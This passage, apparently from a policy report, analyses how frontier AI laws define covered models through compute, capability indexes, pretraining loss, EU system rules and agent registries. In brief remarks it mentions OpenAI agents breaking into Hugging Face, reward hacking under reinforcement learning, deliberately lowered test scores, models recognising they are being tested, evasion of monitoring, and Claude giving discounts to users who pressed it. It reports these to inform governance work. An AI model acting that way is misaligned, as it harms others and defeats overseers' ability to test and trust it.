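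Even if a court agreed to treat the second product as a single model, a regulator would still have to argue that the company *trained* it with more than 10^26 operations. That argument is plausible if the company trained the router and the models together, but much less plausible if it connected finished models afterwards.

If the models come from other companies, the firm that combines them has even fewer legal duties. Under New York's amended law, firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original developers keep their duties for any component that is itself a frontier model, but they may not know what else is in the product.

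### Merged models and models that keep learning

Developers can *merge* models, for example by averaging the weights of two versions with the same structure. The European Commission cites merging as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore reads "model" broadly and treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider that merges models must add up the computation used to train each set of weights. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

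The sum is less clear when both versions come from the same original model. For example, the original might take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each version another 5 × 10^23 of fine-tuning. The total is then 9 × 10^24 if the provider counts the original run once, or 1.7 × 10^25 if it counts that run twice. The guidelines don't specify which count to use. Counting the run once seems more natural, because the computation happened only once.

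The American laws are vaguer about merging. They refer to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, which leaves open whether the second model's training counts. Merging takes very little computation, so a person who merges two downloaded models is in much the same position as the start-up that fine-tunes one. More generally, Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that developers can reach a capability while staying below a training threshold by building on earlier models.

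*Continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, would make the word "trained" even harder to apply. (An agent that saves notes between sessions is not an example, because its weights stay the same.) Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then updates it from users' conversations, using 10^24 operations a week. The total would pass 10^26 in the eleventh week. The state laws appear to count such updates, so the model would become a frontier model without any new release.

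California's reporting duty applies to a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The model in this example is already in use, and each weekly update changes it only slightly. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial, so the company largely decides when the next report is due. The law also counts modifications that "the developer applies", a phrase that may not cover updates a customer's copy makes to itself.

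In Europe, a recital to the AI Act describes the cumulative total as computation that improves the model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, however, providers whose models start below the threshold must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The guidelines are not binding, so a provider could ask the Court of Justice to follow the recital. The Act's definition of an AI *system* allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", as the European Commission notes in its FAQ, but the extra duties for systemic risk depend on the definition of a model.

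### Could weaker agents be generally capable together?

In all these designs, at least one company knows what it has put together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arise without anyone planning it. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. It argues that AGI might first appear as a *patchwork* of agents, none of them generally capable, whereas most safety research assumes that a single developer will build it as a single system.

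The argument starts from the premise that each agent's training, tools and scaffold make it good at some tasks and poor at others. A top general model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and more developers build them. Communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier for agents to find one another and pass on work. A network with enough different skills can handle tasks that no member could do alone, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could.

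In their example, a coordinating agent has to write a financial report. It asks one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run code that analyses the trends. No single agent has all these abilities, but the group can produce the report. The agents differ mainly in their tools, which weakens the example, because one capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the same job.

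Some of the evidence Tomašev and colleagues used is also out of date. They noted that most models could complete software tasks of less than three hours, but AISI has since estimated a horizon of about 14 hours for the best models on cyber tasks. A single system now seems a more likely route to general capability than it did then. But a group of models would still matter for frontier laws, even without reaching AGI, if models below the threshold could together do what makes a covered model dangerous.

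The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that groups of agents can already cause harm, but not whether weak agents become much stronger by working together. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving groups and single agents the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, which is equivalent to completing 54% of tasks instead of 30%. On a planning game where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

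Groups of agents lose some of their budget to communication, and the summaries they pass to each other leave things out. Mistakes can also spread between agents. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This result is mixed for Tomašev and colleagues, because groups help most when their members are weak, which is the case that matters for models below a threshold, but the benefit shrinks as the members improve.

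Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect little from groups. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a group's members pass on. If the members produce *M* from *C* alone, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing information along can lose some of it but can't add any, so an ideal single agent does at least as well as the group.

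In tests of four models on questions that require several linked facts, with 500 tokens of reasoning per question, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, pairs of agents that debated each other 38.0%, and a planner with a chain of workers 37.6%. The groups did better than single agents at 100 tokens, but the models hardly reasoned at that budget.

The inequality does not apply if another agent has a private database or a tool the first one lacks, because *M* then contains information not in *C*. It also describes an ideal reader, while real models overlook things in long documents. Tran and Kiela accept that a group can catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) identifies a related limit on groups. Each agent can read only so much text, so a coordinator can take in reports from only so many others.

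These comparisons give both sides the same amount of computation, which is fair for judging which design is better. The American laws put no limit on inference compute, so a group may have much more of it than a single agent, and its members can use the extra if the task divides well. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a group of agents that writes software along with a proof that it works, splitting the proof into smaller goals. Up to about 1,200 calls to the model, giving the group more calls worked better than starting a second, independent copy of it. For agents working in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

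Adding agents can take a lot of computation, however. In application-building tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight and more in larger groups. None of these experiments tested whether a group of models below a legal threshold could match a model above it at a dangerous task. They show that organisation can matter a great deal, but mostly on tasks that split into parts someone can check.

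If such a group did emerge, there might be nobody to hold legally responsible. Illinois defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which could cover companies that deliberately pool their agents. That definition would be hard to apply to hundreds of firms whose agents merely buy services from one another, and the law would still apply only if someone had trained a frontier model.

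### Definitions that name an architecture

Lawmakers could avoid words like "generality" by describing how a model works. A law might cover every *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, with more than 100 billion parameters. Developers could check their own designs against this definition before training, and an inspector with access could confirm the result. Biden's order did this to a small extent. Its broader definition mentioned *self-supervision*, a training method in which the right answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a text, along with a minimum number of parameters.

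Features like these go out of date quickly. A recital of the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general-purpose, but the Commission's guidelines use training compute instead, which reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data. In the guidelines' list of example models, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while another with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because it learned from about eleven times as much text. A limit of a billion parameters would cover only the first, although the second took more compute.

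Developers may also redesign their models to avoid an architectural test. Cutting computation usually weakens a model, but replacing some of a transformer's layers with another mechanism, or training a model with 99 billion weights on more data, may sacrifice almost no capability. The law would then change how models are designed without making them safer.

Technology-neutral wording stays useful for longer. The AI Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents. However, the Commission says only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model, and it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A developer with an unusual case may have to wait for a court ruling. *Legal Considerations* warns that such uncertainty leads some companies to do more than the law requires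 and others to break it by accident.

A law can include details about specific architectures without excluding others, as long as those details don't determine which models it covers. The European guidelines give a formula for estimating the training compute of some transformers, but providers may use any method they expect to be accurate within 30%. The compute threshold would still apply if transformers disappeared, even though the formula would no longer be useful.

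How specific the wording should be also depends on whether the design it has to cover exists yet.

| Design | Words that cause the problem | When the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised biological model | "Broad data", "generality" | Now |
| Product with several models | "A model" | Now, if its models are all below the threshold |
| Merged model | "Trained", "a preceding foundation model" | Now in the American laws; European guidelines mostly address it |
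| Model that keeps learning in use | "Trained", "deploy" | Mainly in future, if developers replace separate releases with constant updates |
| Patchwork of independent agents | "A model", "developer" | In future, if such groups become generally capable |
| New type of network | Any named architecture | In future, and only if a law names one |

For biological models, lawmakers can examine existing examples and write a specific test, as Biden's order did. They have much less evidence to work from when the system is a patchwork of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A regulator would need records from many companies to detect either, and training a model with more than 10^26 operations does not oblige a developer to provide them.

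## Could the law count inference compute or measured capability?

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute people use to run a model after release. Lawmakers could count that compute too, or they could replace the threshold with a test of what the model can do. Either change would bring the legal test closer to capability. But when developers finish a model, they know how much compute they used to train it, not how much people will use to run it or everything it can do.

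### Which controls on inference already exist

In September 2026 Ansari published a survey of what a government could do if it regulated the running of models as well as their training. Of the twenty mechanisms it covers, six monitor how people use a model, seven check that a provider's records are true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates the readiness of each, based largely on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered their customers in May 2026.

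| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In use at a major provider | 15 | Counting tokens per request, tracing requests to an account, filtering outputs, limiting tokens per minute, suspending a customer |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Recording which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request uses; running a model in sealed hardware that can prove what it ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
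| Speculative | 1 | Using the power consumption of each request as a signal |

Companies need most of the fifteen to run their business. They count tokens to bill customers and limit tokens per minute to share out capacity. A regulator could therefore get a decent estimate of inference compute from any large provider, since each token takes about two operations for every weight in use.

The rating shows that a product exists, but not that it would stop anyone. Ansari also judged each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, who differ in resources and in whether they develop, deploy, use or fine-tune the model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped one, and three against the best-equipped. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because nearly all rely on the provider's cooperation. If someone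 downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, no provider has a record of its use.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater rescored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Products can also be discontinued, and an OpenAI evaluation service that Ansari cites as evidence was due to close on 30 November 2026.

Rate limits already restrict how quickly customers can use a model, but they hardly affect large customers. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allowed up to 10 million. The largest budget in AISI's short hacking tasks was 50 million tokens. Sending that many would take about 28 hours at the lowest tier's rate and five minutes at the highest. Small customers may be able to shorten the delay by opening more accounts.

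Mechanisms like these are better suited to setting providers' duties than to deciding whom the law covers. A law could require a covered provider to keep token records or look into unusually heavy use, but it would still need another test to decide which providers and models it covers.

### One score for training and inference

A combined trigger could add weighted logarithms of the two kinds of computation:

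score = *a* log₁₀(training compute) + *b* log₁₀(inference compute),

where *a* and *b* are the weights. Logarithms suit the purpose because capability often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in computation. With both weights set to 1, a model trained with 10^26 operations and run with 10^13 scores 26 + 13 = 39. A model trained with 10^25 and run with 10^15 scores 25 + 15 = 40. A training threshold ranks the first model higher, while the combined score ranks the second higher.

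The ranking depends on the weights. If *b* is less than half of *a*, the first model scores higher again. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, for example, the scores are 29.25 and 28.75. No single pair of weights suits every task, since in AISI's tests extra tokens kept improving results in hacking but not in clinical questions. The formula also lets inference make up for any lack of training. A small model trained with 10^20 operations and then run for another 10^20 would score 40 too. If it had a billion parameters, it could write 50 billion tokens with that inference compute and still fail at anything difficult. Lawmakers could also require a minimum of training compute, but that would bring back a version of the old threshold.

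Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count inference per token, per answer, per task or over a year. At the size Nesov guessed for the Claude Opus 4 models, a single token takes about 10^12 operations, an 800-word answer about 10^15, and a task of 50 million tokens about 4.5 × 10^19. If training took 10^26 operations, the same model would score 38 per token, 41 per answer or nearly 46 per task. Counting all use over a year would mostly measure popularity, because a simple chatbot with 100 million users uses far more computation than one hacking agent.

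After a model is released, each user chooses how much inference to buy. Suppose the law counts per task and sets the threshold at 45. A model's customers usually stay around 43, but then one runs a job a hundred times larger and reaches 45. The developer should have tested the model before release, but the duty to do so arose only when that job ran. It is also unclear whether the duty should fall on the developer or the customer, and whether it ends with the job. If the developer has published the weights, it may never learn of the job.

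The law could instead count the most inference compute that a provider allows per task, which the provider knows in advance. A customer could then exceed that amount by splitting a job into several smaller tasks and passing notes between them. Downloadable models have no maximum, so this rule would cover all of them, however weak.

An inference threshold would also go out of date. Ansari expects the inference compute needed for a given capability to keep falling, as it does in training, so a threshold that identifies powerful use today will miss it later. It seems more practical to leave inference out of the trigger and require developers of covered models to test them with large amounts of inference compute. This would still miss capable models below the training threshold, which a capability test could find.

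### Fixed and moving standards

A law that defines frontier AI by measured capability needs a threshold. The threshold can be fixed, such as a particular dangerous skill, or relative to the best models of the time.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes fixed standards that several developers already apply to themselves. They specify dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. A test for biological attacks might have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, with and without access to the model. If 5% succeed without it and 30% with it, the model adds 25 percentage points. A law could cover every model that adds more than, say, 20 percentage points.

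A trigger based on measured capability stays close to the harm. If a model can guide a novice through an attack in 2026, it can still do so in 2030, when it is far from the best. But someone must first think of the harm and build a test for it. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. If every new model passes a test of weapon-making, the trigger should cover every new model, so saturation isn't always a defect. It is a defect when lawmakers choose a test only because it is hard at the time, which is a weakness of SB 1047's performance clause.

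Moving standards target the most advanced models, for which nobody yet knows which tests to run. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition excludes a new model slightly weaker than the market leader, although its risks would be almost the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any general-purpose AI that trails the best by a year or less.

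Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues for a legal definition that changes as capabilities advance. A fixed number of operations reflects the technology of the year it was chosen, whereas a moving definition would follow the frontier whether progress came from bigger training runs, better algorithms or longer reasoning. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" already moves with the frontier on paper, but in practice the 10^25 presumption often determines which models qualify.

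A moving standard also stops covering models that are still dangerous. A model that writes working exploits can still do so after better models appear, and if its weights are public, criminals can use it for years. A law could combine fixed tests for known dangers with a moving standard for models too new for anyone to know what to test.

Companies might object that their legal status would depend on what their competitors release. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by naming a reference model each January and using it all year. It would still have to decide whether unreleased models count as the state of the art. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That gap equals about half a year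 of progress at the pace Epoch AI has measured on its similar index. A company eight months behind the best public model would then be more than a year behind the best internal one, and would escape a law that used internal models, which most outsiders can't test, as the reference.

### How a capability index works

A regulator needs a common scale to say that one model is a year behind another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so that new, harder ones can take over as old ones saturate. The index uses the S-shaped curve described earlier and gives a model more credit for doing well on benchmarks that are difficult for capable models.

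The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and may change those values as it adds models and benchmarks. A statute that set its threshold at 150 could therefore change in meaning without a vote, unless it also named the version of the index. When the index appeared, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

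The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a model "a year behind" would score about 14 points below the leader. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the leading score, 166. That would put the threshold at 152, and GPT-5 would fall just below it. A simpler rule, which wouldn't require estimating the yearly pace, would cover any model at least as good as the best one of twelve months earlier.

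A capability threshold would be less precise than it looks. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress. A model's score also averages over fields that pose different risks. Lee ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.1 second overall with 164, behind GPT-6 Astra, but ahead of Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164. A threshold of 165 on the overall index would cover only Astra, although a regulator worried about hacking might well be more interested in Fable.

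The choice of index can also determine whether a threshold covers a model. The AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on the AECI, more than ten points above its score on Epoch's index, so a threshold of 170 would cover it only on the AECI. The two indexes use different tests, and Anthropic runs its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

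### The exchange over pretraining loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about a measure that looks much simpler. *Pretraining loss* describes how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In its usual form,

loss = average of −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 50% every time, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 90%, the loss is about 0.11. *Perplexity* expresses the same thing as *e*^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

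On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Companies would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and a fall in it may warn of new abilities that nobody is testing for. It can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposed an industry standard for slowing development, but a law could use the same measure as a trigger.

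Anthropic's answer came on 4 December, when Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and set out three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The main one is that it takes no account of what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 gives them, include these:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
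| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability, which is about a year and a half of progress at the pace Epoch measured. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The capability scores come from Anthropic, which was arguing against the measure, but Epoch's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores, 143 and 147.

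The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, but the public capability index has not sped up nearly as much. OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase that its models were not trained on, so it may be a weak indicator of skill in biology.

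Readers also can't compare the table's OpenAI rows with its Claude rows, because the companies use different text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's smaller tokens would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. A regulator could fix this problem by measuring loss per character and using the same text for every company.

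Cheating would be harder to prevent with a threshold based on pretraining loss than with one based on a capability index. A developer can make its model's loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining or the training objective, without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A developer can lower its score on a capability index only by making the product worse or testing it dishonestly.

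Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

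Loss can still be useful. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite its flaws, provided that a reasonable third party applies it and other limits can be added later. But a law that used loss alone would repeat the error of a training-compute threshold by relying on a number that describes how the developer made the model and only loosely indicates what it can do.

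### Can regulators rely on capability tests?

Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, while a compute threshold applies from the start. Forecasts can give an earlier estimate of capability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods by checking them against past results. Some predict a benchmark score directly from computation or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. Apollo Research's summary of the work, published under the same title, describes a method that uses release date to predict a rating based on human votes, then uses that rating to predict scores in software repair, hacking and AI research.

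A forecast from release date gives every model launched on the same day the same score, so a regulator can use it to estimate roughly where the frontier will be but not whose model will reach it. Predictions from a model's own loss are more specific, and Kaplan says that Anthropic's researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. These are still forecasts, and later reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger. A law could require developers to test models at set points during training and impose duties when a model first passes the test. That would catch a dangerous model before release, though perhaps after staff had started to use it.

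Measured capability also depends on the test setup. AISI's figures of 2 hours and 14 hours for the same frontier show how much the token budget alone can matter. Apollo Research gives two forecasts, a low one for agents with little tuning and a high one for agents with improved scaffolds, tools and prompts. A regulator could fix the budget and scaffold in its rules, which would make results comparable but would miss what an attacker with more resources could do. It could instead require developers to keep raising the budget until scores level off. This would better reflect the real danger but cost much more, and in AISI's hacking tests many models were still improving at the budget limit.

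A developer that wants to avoid the law can lower its model's score in many ways, such as choosing a clumsy scaffold, stopping the test early or training the model to fail certain questions. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because none of the providers whose evaluation services Ansari examined cryptographically signs test results, and the reports depend on the developer's honesty. Independent testers can run the model themselves, and Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors briefly train it further to bring out hidden skills. But an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

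Regulators mostly take the developer's word for training compute, so capability tests are not unusual in relying on the developer. But an inspector with access to the records can check the training compute total, while a low test score might mean either that the model is weak or that the testing was inadequate.

Cost is also a problem, because a company would have to test its model thoroughly just to learn that the law doesn't apply to it. Training compute could still serve as a cheap first filter that spares most companies this expense, but the threshold would need to be well below today's to catch efficiently trained models. If it were 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million at one dollar per 10^18 operations, many start-ups would have to run a short standard test, and only those whose models did well would have to run the expensive tests.

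## What would change if the law defined systems?

A law could define frontier AI by the finished product instead of the model inside it. Suppose two retailers build customer-service agents on the same model.

| Feature | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order database | Order database, email, payments, account settings |
| Permissions | Can only read | Can refund money and change passwords |
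| Autonomy | An employee approves every reply | Nobody approves anything in advance |
| Number of agents | One | Starts more when the queue gets long |
| People reached | 2,000 a month | 2 million a month |
| Safeguards | The employee's check | A limit of $50 per refund |

A test of the model treats these agents alike, as it does Fable and Mythos. A test of the system would separate them, even if the model were far below today's compute thresholds. Regulators could count customers and agents fairly easily. Autonomy is harder to measure because it comes in degrees. An agent might need approval for every action, only for payments, or for none. If the trigger also took safeguards into account, a company could leave the law's scope by adding a filter. If the filter later failed, perhaps nobody would notice that the law should cover the company again.

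The EU AI Act already regulates AI systems as well as general-purpose models. It classifies systems mainly by what people use them for.

### How Europe decides that a system is high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and most of its remaining duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside inspection under EU law, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

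Classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider has in mind. Regulators identify that use from the provider's instructions, advertisements, public statements and technical documents. A company could therefore use the same model in a high-risk system that ranks job applicants and in an ordinary system that summarises meetings.

This test has little to do with capability. A simple credit-scoring program can be high-risk, while an agent with advanced hacking skills may not be. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sort common agents into nine categories and find that their legal treatment depends on their field, their actions and whose rights they affect. A recruitment agent is high-risk, but an agent that writes code, tests it and installs it on a trial server mainly has to meet transparency rules, plus cybersecurity rules if the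 code goes into certain products. Yet skill with code is one of the main reasons for frontier laws. If lawmakers replaced the compute threshold with Europe's list of uses, they would mostly regulate different AI for different reasons. The Commission can add uses to the list, but someone has to foresee each one.

A general-purpose agent has no single use, so regulators have to decide what its provider intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer would not be enough, so an agent whose terms forbid hiring decisions would still be high-risk if the company's advertisement showed a manager using it to rank applicants.

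On this reading, a very capable hacking agent could come under the high-risk rules because its provider also let people use it to sort job applications. A competitor with an equally capable agent could avoid those rules by selling it only to programmers and saying so in all its materials.

The Act's duties also suit agents badly. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easy to measure for a program that labels images. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, contrast that case with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who pushed for them. An accuracy score would not describe that failure well, because each sale may have gone through correctly. Other duties, such as keeping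 logs and allowing human oversight, would be more useful.

Europe has not yet tried any of this on a large scale. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind courts even when final. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses will apply from December 2027 and those for products from August 2028. The standards bodies responsible for turning the duties into technical requirements missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026.

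### Who answers for an agent

The Act divides responsibility among three roles, although one company can hold more than one of them. If an employer buys an agent to rank applicants, the duties fall roughly like this:

| Role | In this example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the general-purpose model | Document it for companies that build on it; if it poses systemic risk, also test it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
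| System provider | Builds and sells the agent | For a high-risk system, manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security |
| Deployer | Uses the agent to rank applicants | Separate, lighter duties about how it uses the system |

The division works well when a company sells a product made for hiring. It becomes uncertain when an employee asks a general-purpose agent to filter a folder of applications. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper about a safety benchmark for agents, argues that the agent's provider must then meet the high-risk duties, because a user's request cannot change the purpose the provider intended for the system.

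Under the Act, however, a person who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Lenhart and colleagues cite the example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. The teacher or the school might have to carry out the risk management and write the documentation that the Act requires of a software company.

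The draft guidelines suggest that the system was already high-risk if the provider's materials did not clearly exclude grading. In that case, the provider has the duties and the school is only a deployer. If the provider clearly excluded grading throughout its materials, the school arguably changed the system's purpose and became the provider.

In the second outcome, the same exclusion that makes the school responsible for the system could also deny it the help it needs. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help whoever takes over its role. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

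Europe's approach handles groups of agents better than the American laws do. *Boiling the Frog* interprets the draft guidelines as treating several AI systems as one high-risk system if their linked actions contribute to a high-risk use. A company could not then escape the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third send the rejections.

The Act has more difficulty with systems that change after release. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates managers liked and gradually comes to prefer people from two universities, though its weights and tools haven't changed since it was sold. The provider must decide whether this is adaptation it had planned for or a *substantial modification*, which can require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet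 the Act's requirements.

### Registering agents

A law could also require people to register agents before anyone has decided which ones are dangerous. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for agents that take fairly general instructions, make a plan and act on it with tools that affect the world.

Hadfield borrows an example from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to turn the money into $1 million by selling products online. The agent might commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. If it then fails to pay a supplier, the obvious person to sue is the user who started the agent, but the supplier may have no way to find out who that is.

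Company law solved a similar problem by making businesses register a name and an address where courts can serve legal papers. An agent register would similarly link each agent to a responsible person or company. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, as a bank checks that a new customer's company exists. The authorities could then stop a badly behaved agent from trading by cancelling its registration. If lawmakers later allowed agents to own property and be sued themselves, the register would also record their assets and obligations.

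Independent action in a market triggers registration here, so the register covers agents built on small models as well as those built on frontier models. That makes it useful for disputes, but a regulator could not use it to identify which agents could help someone build a weapon. Hadfield treats identifying those agents as a separate task. The paper also describes a confidential government register of frontier models, which Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023 with an initial threshold just above the size of GPT-4.

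Cancelling an agent's registration stops it only if it needs other people's cooperation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so requiring businesses to check registrations would not have kept them out. A lawmaker would also have to decide what counts as one agent. If a retailer's system starts 500 helpers on a busy afternoon and closes them in the evening, registering each helper would be pointless, but registering the whole system would hide which helper placed a bad order.

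### Multiplying compute by autonomy and reach

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score that keeps training compute but adjusts it for how people use the model. The idea comes from banking, where regulators require a bank to hold more capital against a risky loan than against a safe one of the same size. The score, called *effective compute-at-risk*, is

score = *C* × *A* × *R*,

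where *C* is effective training compute, *A* is autonomy and *R* is reach. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 matches the most independent system in the industry, and a reach of 1 matches the most widely deployed.

| Deployment | *C* | *A* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular independent agent | 5 × 10^25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| Large model under tight control | 2 × 10^26 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 × 10^24 |
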